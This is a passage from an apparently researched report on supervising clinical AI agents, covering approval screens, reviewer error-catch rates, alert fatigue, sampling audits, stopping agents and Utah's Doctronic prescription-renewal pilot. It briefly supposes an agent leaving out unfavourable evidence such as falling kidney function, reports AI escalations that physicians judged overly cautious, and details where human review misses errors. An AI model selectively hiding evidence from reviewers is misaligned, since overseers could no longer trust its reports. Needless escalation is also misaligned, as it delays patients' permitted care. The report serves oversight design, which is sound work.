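The first line of the approval request should come from the order itself, because the agent's description can differ from it. Ordinary software should fetch the lab values and their dates directly from the record. If the agent chose the evidence, it could leave out a fall in kidney function for the same reason that it proposed a wrong dose.

#### Showing what is uncertain

An agent can be unsure because doctors themselves would disagree about the case, or because it has seen too few patients like this one. LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinician's Veto*, asked 136 US prescribers what an AI system should show them in each situation. When the case was ambiguous, 71% wanted a summary of the competing options and 15% wanted the clinical data without a recommendation. When the system lacked experience of such cases, 47% wanted only the data and 37% wanted the options. LaRocco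 and colleagues favour showing no recommendation in the second situation, because a reviewer may defer to a suggestion that has no sound basis. The division among prescribers suggests that a clinic should try both versions with its own staff.

A confidence score is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning the system is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. LaRocco and colleagues note that language models tend to be overconfident. The "unknown" line on Mrs. Keller's screen avoids this problem because software can detect a missing blood pressure reading without relying on the model's confidence score.

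#### Four choices and a deadline

Doctors need more options than approving or rejecting an agent's proposal. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes an approval screen for Google's research system g-AMIE, designed with the help of ten outpatient physicians. The screen showed the full conversation with the patient on the left, a structured note in the middle and a draft message to the patient on the right. The physician could edit the note and the message, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. In interviews after the trial, physicians said they wanted more flexible ways to escalate care and to contact the patient themselves. For the diuretic, a "take over" option would stop the agent from acting on the dose while the doctor phones Mrs. Keller.

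An edited order has to pass through the gate again, since a doctor in a hurry can type 800 instead of 80. If the doctor rejects an order, the software should record why and prevent the agent from sending the same proposal to a colleague who may be less careful.

The right deadline for approval depends on how quickly waiting becomes dangerous. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chat service from the telehealth company Alan, in which a general practitioner has to rate every AI reply within 15 minutes. A routine prescription renewal can wait two days if the patient still has tablets. An order that nobody has approved by the deadline should not take effect. But the delay can harm a patient who is retaining fluid, so the software has to keep passing the request to other named people until one of them answers.

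An approval can also go out of date. If a new potassium result arrives after the doctor clicks "approve" but before the pharmacy receives the order, the gate should cancel the approval and show her the new value.

### Every case, batches or flagged cases

| Arrangement | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each case separately | Dose changes, first disclosures | Takes the most time, and attention fades |
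| Approve a batch on one screen | Similar, low-risk renewals | One click can release the odd one out |
| Approve only flagged cases | Frequent actions with a tested way to find risky ones | Nobody reviews an error that the flag misses |

Batch approval works best when the cases are alike. If 29 patients are renewing a drug at an unchanged dose and a thirtieth had a hospital stay last month, the doctor may spot the exception sooner in a table that highlights it than on 30 separate screens. The doctor still has to judge each row. A "select all" button would make the batch a blanket approval, which does not count as authorisation of the individual case under Liu and Liu's scheme. The clinic could leave the exceptions out of the batch and open each one on its own screen.

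If a doctor reviews only flagged cases, the agent handles all the others without approval, so the clinic has to justify that autonomy separately. The safety of this arrangement depends on whether the agent flags the right cases. In the survey by LaRocco and colleagues, 67% of prescribers would not permit AI prescribing without a mechanism that halts the agent and calls a clinician when its confidence is low. Compared with an agent that has no such mechanism, they rated an agent with a calibrated one as safer (3.7 on a five-point scale) and an agent with an uncalibrated one as less safe (2.1). These are opinions about hypothetical systems, but the low score for uncalibrated mechanisms makes sense because staff who trust an unreliable flag may stop looking for errors elsewhere.

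Someone also has to set the confidence threshold below which the agent stops. About 60% of the prescribers wanted a regulator, an independent clinical board or a similar body to set it, and only 5% wanted AI companies to do so. Fixed triggers, such as a new drug, an old lab result or a recent hospital stay, are easier to test than a confidence threshold and should come first.

### Whether reviewers catch errors

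Most of the evidence comes from people reviewing drafts or receiving advice. These tasks resemble approving an agent's order, but unlike a doctor who asks for advice, a doctor approving an order may be seeing the case for the first time.

#### An agent's proposals

Vedadi and colleagues tested approval of an agent's work directly, though with actors as patients. In 60 scenarios, an AI agent called g-AMIE questioned the patient by text and then wrote a note, a diagnosis, a plan and a draft message. It was not allowed to give individual medical advice, and a second AI agent checked each reply for it. The system held the diagnosis and plan until a physician released them. Two other groups did the same task under the same rules. One was made up of primary care physicians with a median of 4.5 years of experience, and the other of nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Twenty experienced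 physicians reviewed the results without knowing whether a person or an AI had taken the history.

The physicians accepted g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios. Their review took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. Independent doctors who compared the notes before and after editing found that the edits made g-AMIE's diagnoses more appropriate in only about 7% of scenarios and less appropriate in 22%. They judged the supervising physician's final decision favourably in half of the cases, and their usual complaint was that the physician had not edited the note properly.

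The result is discouraging for anyone who expects review to improve an agent's work, but it does not show that review is useless. Vedadi and colleagues did not plant errors, so they could not measure what share of errors physicians caught, but they found that physicians consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up. The reviewers and the raters may also have had different ideas of what a note is for. Physicians reported that reviewing took a lot of effort, partly because g-AMIE's notes were much longer than notes written by humans. g-AMIE ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now old, and Google tested its own product.

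Agents that prepare orders have less evidence behind them. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) describes Decision2Care, an agent that chooses from a fixed set of options. At each stage it records the evidence available and the probability it gave each option, and a clinician can use this record to decide whether to approve, modify or reject the order. The evaluation used past cases, so it is still unknown how clinicians would use the record or whether it would change their decisions. Xu, Ko and Kvedar (2026), in *AI agents in clinical practice*, surveyed clinical agents and found no peer-reviewed evaluation for most of them. They also warn that an agent's error can spread through several dependent steps before a person intervenes. A doctor who approves the last step may therefore need to see the earlier ones.

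#### Drafts with planted errors

The clearest measurement of missed errors comes from a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, which PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises. Twenty primary care doctors in the Baltimore and Washington area each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The researchers checked whether the doctors removed the errors before "sending" the replies.

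On average, each doctor missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Each of the four faulty drafts got past at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and only one doctor corrected all four. Yet 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy. The study was small, no real patient was waiting for a reply, and four errors can't represent every kind of mistake. It is still the best available evidence that clinicians can approve routine text without catching its errors, because the doctors could edit every draft and left most of the errors uncorrected.

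*For the record*, a review of research on AI-written clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician who was at the visit probably remembers what the note should contain, but a doctor who opens an agent's proposal without prior context has no such memory to check it against. The same paper warns that omissions are especially hard to notice. A wrong dose is at least visible in the draft, while a draft that omits a warning about dizziness may look complete. The approval screen should therefore list the facts each kind of order needs and mark any that are missing.

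#### Advice that is sometimes wrong

A randomised trial in *NEJM AI* gave 44 physicians six invented cases and optional access to GPT-4o. For one group, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the model's suggestions. According to NEJM Clinician, this group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, even though all the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Training is worth having, but a clinic can't rely on it as the main defence against model errors.

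More experienced reviewers resist wrong advice better, but it still often misleads them. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammography images alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20% in the least experienced group and from 82% to 46% in the most experienced. Real products should not be wrong 30% of the time, so the effect may differ in size in practice. However, clinicians could come to trust an agent in the same way if it performs well for a month before its first serious mistake.

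Citations can make wrong advice more persuasive. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 physicians who work in dermatology. The physicians answered questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Overall, the advice raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 cases if one did.

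Those numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign which answers looked well supported. The pattern is still a problem for approval screens because nearly every guide to oversight recommends showing the evidence. A link to a genuine guideline on fluid overload would make a higher diuretic dose look justified even if Mrs. Keller's kidneys could not tolerate it, which is why her screen has an "against" line. Explanations alone are not a reliable remedy either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study in which biased AI recommendations reduced clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

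For the riskiest orders, the clinic could ask the doctor to enter the dose she would choose before showing her the agent's. If the two differ, she has to think about why. This takes longer and would be excessive for routine renewals.

#### Why some studies find little harm

Other research seems much more reassuring. In a randomised trial, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found that pathologists were misled into adopting a wrong AI result in only 0.2% of observations. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found automation bias at a rate of about 7% in a pathology experiment.

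Much of the difference comes from the denominator. The 0.2% is a share of all observations, including those in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, only 23 of 736 decisions (3%) changed from right to wrong after the physician saw the AI's answer. But in the 48 decisions in which the physician was right and the AI was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer 17 times (35%). For an approval step, the clinic needs to know what share of *wrong* proposals its reviewers stop.

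*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a live trial of a chatbot that prepares patients' referrals to specialists. Software could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had received the chatbot's help from those of doctors who had not, which is good evidence that doctors in this service were not copying its output wholesale. However, the notes may have been similar because the doctors paid the chatbot little attention, and the trial doesn't show what they would have done with a wrong suggestion.

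### When warnings become routine

Reviewers can also fail by dismissing correct warnings. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* quotes a definition of alert fatigue as a doctor's declining response to a type of alert after seeing it repeatedly. Doctors at two large US medical centres overrode 83.3% of drug allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013.

Clinicians can face a very large number of alerts. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* counted 4.4 million in two Saudi hospitals, with more than three for every drug ordered for inpatients. Staff overrode 95% of them and gave no reason for 38%. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* found an override rate of 64% in a busy emergency department, where senior doctors overrode their alerts only a little less often than trainees (56%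 versus 64%).

Many alerts are pointless, so a high override rate doesn't prove that doctors are careless. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a hospital whose new system produced 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it with stricter criteria, which cut alerts by 75% and made doctors more willing to accept it.

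Unlike an alert, which interrupts a doctor who has already decided on an order, an approval request presents an order that an agent chose. In both cases, the fastest click usually lets the order through. If nearly every request is fine, approving becomes a habit. The clinic should therefore not give "approve" a keyboard shortcut or a larger button than "reject", or add a warning to every screen.

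Clinicians still ignore warnings when a language model generates them. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in 16 Kenyan clinics with 103 clinicians and 9,691 patients. In one group, GPT-4o read each record as the clinician wrote it and displayed a green, yellow or red signal with advice. The clinicians could ignore the signal and the advice.

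Six family physicians reviewed 1,000 of the red signals. They judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, but the clinicians followed it fully in only 20%, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The reviewers considered the clinician's response unjustified in 72% of cases. In the trial, the rate of treatment failure within 14 days was not significantly different with the AI (2.2%) and without it (2.0%).

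These warnings were only advice, and the clinicians made too little use of them even though they were mostly good. In Biro and colleagues' study of drafts, the Baltimore and Washington doctors made the opposite mistake and accepted faulty text. In both studies, the clinician often left the order or text unchanged. A red banner on Mrs. Keller's screen may therefore have little effect, so the gate should block the order when a danger is clear enough for a fixed rule.

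### How many errors get through

An approval step's results depend on four numbers. If the agent makes *N* proposals a day, a share *p* of them is wrong, an automatic check stops a share *s* of the wrong ones, and reviewers catch a share *c* of those that remain, then:

errors released per day = *N* × *p* × (1 − *s*) × (1 − *c*)

Suppose a large health service has 1,000 proposals a day and 20 of them (2%) are wrong. If reviewers catch half of the errors, 10 reach patients. If an earlier check stops 60% of the errors, 8 are left for the reviewers, who catch half, and 4 reach patients. These figures are illustrative, and the catch rate is the least certain.

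| Share of errors that reviewers catch | Released without a prior check | Released with a check that stops 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 10 | 4 |
| 33%, as in the study of drafts | 13.3 | 5.3 |
| 20% | 16 | 6.4 |

With the check in place, tired reviewers who catch only 20% of the errors they see release fewer errors than alert reviewers who catch half without it. Reviewers without the check would have to catch 80% to get down to 4 errors a day, and few of the experiments give any reason to expect that. Four errors a day would still add up to about 1,000 in a year of 250 working days.

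*Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* cites a study in which language-model screening combined with physician review detected significantly more medication errors than either did alone. This supports using both layers, but they may miss the same errors. Fixed rules stop obvious errors, such as a dose ten times too high, and leave the subtle ones to the doctor. If the doctor catches only 30% of those, 5.6 errors get through instead of 4.

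The prior check also means the reviewer sees fewer errors. Without it, one proposal in 50 is wrong, so a reviewer who spends 40 seconds on each sees an error about every 33 minutes. With it, about one in 124 is wrong, and she sees an error every 82 minutes. Her attention may well drop during the long runs of correct proposals.

An average catch rate can also hide the effect of fatigue. Reviewers who catch 70% of errors in the first 500 proposals and 30% in the last 500 still catch half overall, but 7 of the 10 errors they release come from the second half. The riskiest proposals should therefore come first in the queue. The effect of time pressure on automation bias is less clear. *Stuck on Suggestions* found no increase in how often the bias occurred, perhaps because there were too few cases to detect one, but pathologists under time pressure seemed to follow wrong advice more closely.

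#### The hours it takes

Reviewing 1,000 proposals at 40 seconds each takes about 11 hours. If no one reviews for more than two hours a day, the service needs six people to finish in a day. Forty seconds is plausible for a routine renewal but not for a long text. *For the record* describes simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. At that speed, the same queue would take 75 hours.

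The prior check barely shortens the queue, since it removes only 12 wrong proposals, or 8 minutes of work. To save time, the service has to send fewer proposals to people. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined a New York health system whose software drafted a reply to every patient message, although 80% of those messages never received a response. Its 75 clinicians used 19.4% of the drafts. An agent should check whether an action is needed before asking someone to approve it.

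Reviewing only flagged cases would save much more time, but whether it is safer depends on the flag. Suppose, again without the prior check, that the flag selects 200 of the 1,000 proposals and these contain 16 of the 20 errors. Review now takes 2.2 hours. The four unflagged errors get through, and if reviewers still catch half of the rest, 12 errors get through in total, more than if they reviewed everything. If the shorter queue helps them catch 75% of the flagged errors, the total falls to 8. If the flag finds only 10 of the 20 errors, the other 10 get through even if reviewers catch every flagged error.

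### Responsibility without control

Critics object that an approval step can expose clinicians to blame for an agent's mistakes without giving them the means to prevent those mistakes. The vendor builds the agent and the hospital sets the pace of work, but the clinician's name is on the approval in the log. LaRocco and colleagues argue that clinicians risk being held accountable by default for actions they can't meaningfully verify. Liability was the main concern in the written comments on their survey. One prescriber wrote, "If providers are taking liability, they should be compensated."

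The study of drafts supports this objection. When at least 13 of 20 doctors miss the same error, it is hard to blame one doctor's carelessness, and punishing her would not help the next doctor catch it.

LaRocco and colleagues surveyed prescribers about four cases in which an AI prescribed a drug and the patient had a serious reaction. In all four, prescribers assigned more responsibility to the developer, the regulator and the health system than to the clinician and the patient. The gap was smallest when the AI had reported low confidence, asked for a review and received the clinician's documented agreement. Clinicians therefore seem willing to accept some responsibility when they have a real decision to make. However, the AI's confidence changed the clinician's share by only 0.16 points on a scale of 0 to 5. Most respondents worked in one university hospital system, and prescribers have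 an interest in keeping their own liability low. The survey also did not test whether they would accept responsibility if they had too little time to study the case.

Redesigning the approval step gives clinicians some of the control they lack. If software settles whatever it can check and the screen shows the facts that count against an order, the doctor has fewer decisions to make and a better chance of getting each one right. She also needs to be able to suspend the agent for a whole class of orders, for example when it has submitted the same duplicate renewal five times in a morning.

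Planted test cases can show whether the redesign works. The clinic adds errors to the queue, based on mistakes its agent has made, and counts how many the reviewers stop. The gate must block these orders even if a reviewer approves them, so that none can reach a pharmacy. Even after 20 tests, a doctor who has caught 10 errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 27% to 73%. Pooling results across a team gives a more precise estimate and makes the tests less likely to become a way of ranking doctors. If most of the team misses one kind of error, the clinic should change the screen or write a rule for that error. The clinic should tell staff that it runs these tests, but not when.

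*Workload limits* reduce the pressure that planted cases can only detect. The gate could cap each reviewer at, say, 45 routine proposals an hour, which at 40 seconds each leaves half the hour free for harder cases. When the queue is full, the agent should stop making non-urgent proposals, because otherwise its speed will set the pace of the review. Utah's draft bill would likewise not count a review by an overloaded clinician as meaningful. A cap will make some patients wait longer for a renewal, and managers may be tempted to raise it whenever the queue grows. The clinic should make any increase depend on the share of planted errors that reviewers catch.

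None of these measures settles who pays when an error gets through. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* states the principle that accountability depends on what each party can know and control, and cites the AMA's proposal to share responsibility. For Mrs. Keller's diuretic, that principle could work as follows:

| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The screen showed her falling kidney function, and the doctor approved the dose without a reason | Mainly the doctor |
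| The clinic's software left the kidney result off the screen | The clinic, and the vendor if it built the screen |
| The doctor had 300 orders to approve in an hour | The clinic |
| The developer changed the model without telling anyone, and it began to propose higher doses | The developer |

LaRocco and colleagues suggest a further division of responsibility, in which the clinician answers for judgment calls in ambiguous cases and the developer answers for cases the system was not competent to handle. This is fair in principle but hard to apply, because someone has to decide afterwards which kind of case it was. If that decision were based on the system's own label, the developer would have a reason to make the system label every hard case ambiguous.

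Courts and insurers may not follow any of these divisions, so the clinic should write its own into the vendor's contract and ask its insurer whether the policy covers approvals of an agent's orders. It should also save the screen as the doctor saw it and record how long she spent on it and how many other requests were waiting. If the log recorded only her click, she could not show that the kidney result was missing.

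## Supervising agents that act without approval of each case

Suppose Mrs. Keller's doctor has approved several hundred of the agent's renewals and found nothing seriously wrong. The clinic may then want to stop asking the doctor to approve each one. Under review after action, the agent renews the drug first, and people or software check all or some of its work later. This moves renewals from A2 to A3, so the clinic needs to know how much evidence justifies the change, how to find errors in renewals that no doctor checked beforehand, and how to withdraw the agent's permission.

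Utah is the fullest public example. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (January 2026) describes the state's programme as the first state-approved one in the US to let an AI system legally take part in decisions on prescription renewals. The system belongs to Doctronic, a telehealth company.

### How Utah's renewals work

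The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. The office, the state's licensing division and Doctronic signed the 12-month agreement in October 2025. The original list of permitted drugs had 192 entries, including blood pressure tablets, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners, and excluded controlled substances. The system may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a drug or change a dose. Furosemide, Mrs. Keller's diuretic, is on the list, so the system could renew her 40 mg tablets but not raise the dose to 80 mg.

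A renewal has four steps:

1. The patient creates an account, proves her identity through an outside company and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or its label.
2. Software matches the name and drug, then searches Surescripts, a national source of prescription data, for a newer prescription. If it finds one with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a doctor.
3. The AI asks about the patient's condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any lab tests she should have had.
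4. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the AI approves the renewal for the pharmacy. Otherwise a doctor licensed in Utah decides.

The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist can see that an AI produced the renewal and can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors.

This process relies heavily on what patients report. Methadone from an addiction clinic often doesn't appear in pharmacy data, so if Mrs. Keller didn't mention hers, the system might miss it. The permitted list includes citalopram and ondansetron, which, like methadone, can disturb the heart's rhythm. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides for its medical board later listed improved requirements for records and continuity of care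 among the changes to the pilot.

The agreement removes the doctor's approval in stages.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

The second phase is the most useful part of this plan because doctors still review every renewal but no longer have to approve it first. This lets the company learn what goes wrong without prior approval before it starts to review only a sample. The review needs a short deadline, which the agreement does not set. A doctor who finds a mistake the same day can often cancel the order before the patient collects her tablets.

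### What a run of clean cases proves

By the rule of three, 250 reviewed renewals without a serious error still allow a true error rate of about 1.2%. The rule comes from the chance of *n* correct renewals in a row, which is (1 − *p*)^*n* if *p* is the true rate and errors occur independently. The highest plausible rate is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

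| Cases without a serious error | Highest plausible error rate | Errors a week at that rate, with 1,000 renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 12 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 2.4 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

If doctors find even one serious error, they need about 4,700 cases instead of 3,000 to keep the upper limit at 0.1%.

The calculation also assumes that doctors notice every error. If they catch only a third, as in the study of drafted replies, the limit after 250 clean cases rises from 1.2% to 3.6%. Spread over 192 drugs, 250 patients average only one or two per drug, so the overall result could be good even if there were a problem with blood thinners. Utah has since changed this rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval.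 This is an improvement, although the limit for each group is still about 1.2%.

### The first results

Data from the first five months came out in May. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. The AI escalated the other 28% of requests. Physicians agreed with 69% of the clinical escalations and considered the remaining 31% overly cautious.

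The 97% agreement rate is generous because the second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had objected to, which could raise the rate but not lower it. A fairer method would also send the second physician a random sample of accepted renewals. Both physicians relied on the information the AI had gathered, so it would be hard for either to notice a question the AI had failed to ask.

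According to the state's slides, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is encouraging, but they could also agree that often if both the doctors and the AI renewed drugs too readily. The sample was small and the data came from the company, so the state has started an independent evaluation.

Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That could help patients who now wait for a doctor unnecessarily, but the tuned system would approve cases that the old one escalated. The earlier reviews contain no evidence about approving those cases, so those cases should go back to phase 1.

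After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic used a published risk scale to rate disagreements between its AI and physicians, and its ratings ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside security test found potential vulnerabilities under adversarial use, but the office judged that the safeguards substantially limited the likelihood of harm to typical users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. All these results come from phase 1, when a doctor approved every renewal, so they provide little evidence of how many errors would reach patients without a doctor's approval.

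### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling on the state to suspend the programme immediately. They warned that patients who keep renewing a drug without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. They also objected that the state had not consulted them. The board's head, Alan Smith, said he and his colleagues learned of the programme from news reports, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press story. The American College of Physicians argued in its own letter that a renewal request may be a chance to notice a worsening condition.

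The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said the programme was already operating safely because a physician still reviewed every renewal. It also said that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, that patients must see a physician at regular intervals, and that the state can change or cancel the pilot.

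The reply justifies continuing phase 1. It is less convincing about the later phases, because the plan then removes the safeguard of physician review. The regular visits partly address the worry about outdated treatment, if the clinician reconsiders the drug during the visit. The dispute also gave the board a larger role, and the board now has a working group that discusses pilot proposals with the office before approval.

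Responsibility for prescriptions renewed by AI is less clear than Utah's description suggests. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that a licensed physician's name is on every prescription and that professional licensing standards have not changed. But in its agreement with Doctronic, the state's licensing division promises not to discipline providers who have no direct contact with the patient merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals. Patients keep their right to sue, and companies in the programme must carry malpractice insurance or cover malpractice costs themselves.

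The FDA's role is also unsettled. Some experts believe that the agency has authority over Doctronic's system, and the company's executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought its permission.

The office has removed butalbital, a headache drug, and flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, from the list. The first term ran to October 2026, and any extension needs a new decision. Utah is expanding the wider programme. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports three new pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review.

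### When a clinic can stop approving each case

The Doctronic agreement lists what to measure in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass marks. Utah is stricter with its newer "care pathway" pilots, in which an AI may diagnose and treat a few conditions such as mild acne. Two independent physicians must first approve every prescription. A pilot can apply to move to later review only after hundreds of cases with at least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops", the conditions that must always halt the AI.

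A pass mark for agreement with physicians is useful only if the clinic defines how to count agreement. Doctronic's renewals would fail a 95% pass mark if judged by the first physician's opinion (91%) but meet it on the more generous count (97%). An agreement rate also counts a missing question about allergies the same as a dangerous renewal, so the clinic should count serious errors separately.

Mrs. Keller's clinic could require all of the following before it lets the agent renew one group of drugs alone:

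- The clinic has confirmed that the law allows it.
- Doctors have reviewed 3,000 renewals in that group without finding a serious error. At 200 a week, this takes 15 weeks.
- Staff have practised cancelling an order at the pharmacies that most patients use.
- A named pharmacist has time each day to review the previous day's renewals.
- Doctors can take all the renewals back the same day. At 40 seconds each, 200 renewals take a little over two hours a week.

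If three thousand is impractical for an uncommon drug, the clinic can accept a higher limit and explain why, or leave the drug at A2. The last condition is easy to meet at first but harder later, because managers may give the doctors other work. A large service can't safely withdraw the agent's permission, however bad the errors are, if it no longer has the 11 hours of doctors' time a day that 1,000 renewals take.

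The clinic should then follow Utah's order and review every renewal within a day before it starts to sample.

### Choosing which cases to check

Random samples often miss rare errors. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 prescription renewals, 10 of them seriously wrong, and doctors review a random 5%. Each error has a 95% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that the review finds none of the ten is about 0.95¹⁰, or 60%.

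| Share reviewed at random | Chance of finding none of the 10 errors | The same, if reviewers notice half of the errors they see |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 78% |
| 10% | 35% | 60% |
| 26% | 5% | 25% |

Utah's phase 3 would use the range in the first two rows, so its reviewers could see nothing wrong for months while rare, serious errors continued.

A clinic can catch more errors with the same number of reviews by concentrating on risky cases. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 renewals have a warning sign, such as a recent hospital stay or a new drug from another doctor, and these contain 7 of the 10 errors. Doctors review a random 400 of these renewals and 100 of the other 9,000. The chance of missing every error falls from 60% to about 3% (0.6⁷ × 0.989³). But if the warning signs are poor and all ten errors are among the other 9,000, the chance of missing every error rises to 89%. The clinic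 should therefore keep some purely random reviews, which are also its only way to discover kinds of error that nobody expected.

The reviews should happen daily. If doctors check renewals only once a month, they may not find a mistake made on the first day until the patient has taken the wrong tablets for 30 days. Before reviewers see the agent's reasons, they should also decide from the patient's record whether they would have renewed the drug.

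Software can check every case for later signs of trouble, including:

- two active orders for the same drug
- a pharmacist's query or a patient's complaint
- an abnormal lab result soon after a renewal
- a hospital admission within 30 days

Most admissions will have nothing to do with the renewal, but they direct a reviewer to cases where an error would have mattered. Reviewing a sample measures how well the agent works but doesn't help the patients left out of it. By following up on these signals, reviewers can still reach some of those patients in time.

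### Taking the permission back

The clinic should decide in advance which problems will lead it to reduce the agent's authority, because managers who have come to depend on the agent will find reasons to wait. The clinic should also fit each response to the problem.

| What happens | Response |
|---|---|
| A patient reports dizziness during a renewal | A doctor takes over her case |
| A reviewer finds a serious error | The whole drug group returns to approval before action |
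| Minor errors exceed the monthly limit | The group returns to full review within a day |
| The agent orders a drug outside its list | The clinic stops the agent |

The monthly error limit should allow for chance. Suppose the clinic accepts minor errors, such as a wrong tablet count, in 1% of renewals and reviews 500 renewals a month. It should then expect about five errors a month. If it downgrades the agent at ten or more, it will do so by chance in about 3% of months when the true error rate is 1%. But if the true rate doubles to 2%, the clinic will miss the change in almost half of months. A lower limit would catch the change sooner but cause more false alarms. A single serious error should be enough to downgrade the agent.

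After a critical failure, a data breach or a severe adverse event, a company in Utah's care pathway pilots must tell the state within 24 hours, pause the autonomous pathway and return to physician review of every case. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy does not list this rule for the renewal pilots, where it is just as necessary.

Any doctor, nurse or pharmacist on duty should be able to downgrade an action without asking a manager, because delaying a needed downgrade can harm many patients, while an unnecessary one takes up some staff time. Before restoring the permission, the clinic should find and fix the cause and repeat the reviews that the fix affects.

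#### Stopping the agent

To stop the whole agent, staff should first make the gate block every new action, then cancel whatever is waiting to go out, then withdraw the agent's credentials. The block comes first because it takes effect even if an old access token still works.

Stopping an agent mid-task can create a new danger. If it has cancelled Mrs. Keller's old order but not yet created the new one, she has no active prescription. The stop procedure should produce a list of unfinished tasks, and a person should work through it the same day. The clinic can avoid this gap by having the software cancel the old order and create the new one in a single operation.

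#### Repairing the damage

| Action | What staff can undo | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Booking | They can cancel or move the visit | A delay, if the right slot has gone |
| Renewal, not yet collected | They can cancel it at the pharmacy | Little, if the pharmacy confirms |
| Renewal, already collected | They can phone her and stop further supplies | The doses she has taken |
| Records sent | They can ask the recipient to delete them | Whatever someone has read or copied |

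Staff should then check whether the agent made the same error with other patients. If it missed a specialist's letter because the letter arrived as a scanned image, it probably missed other scanned letters too.

Everyone affected by an error should hear what happened, what to do now and whom to call. A message such as "Our software renewed a drug that your specialist had stopped. Please don't take any more of it, and call this number today" is better than a general notice about a technical issue. Patients also need information before anything goes wrong. In Utah, Doctronic must tell patients that they are dealing with AI, how it will use their data and how to complain to the state, and patients must acknowledge this before they start.

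Under its agreement with the state, Doctronic reports every month on the renewals its AI accepted and refused, whether physicians agreed with those decisions, complaints, and any harm it learns of. The report must also include excerpts from a random sample of cases. A clinic without such an agreement still has reporting duties. In the United States, sending records to the wrong recipient may be a breach under HIPAA, which generally requires notice to the patient within 60 days. Before the agent starts work, the clinic should list each regulator it must report to, the deadline and the person responsible.

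### A log that people can use

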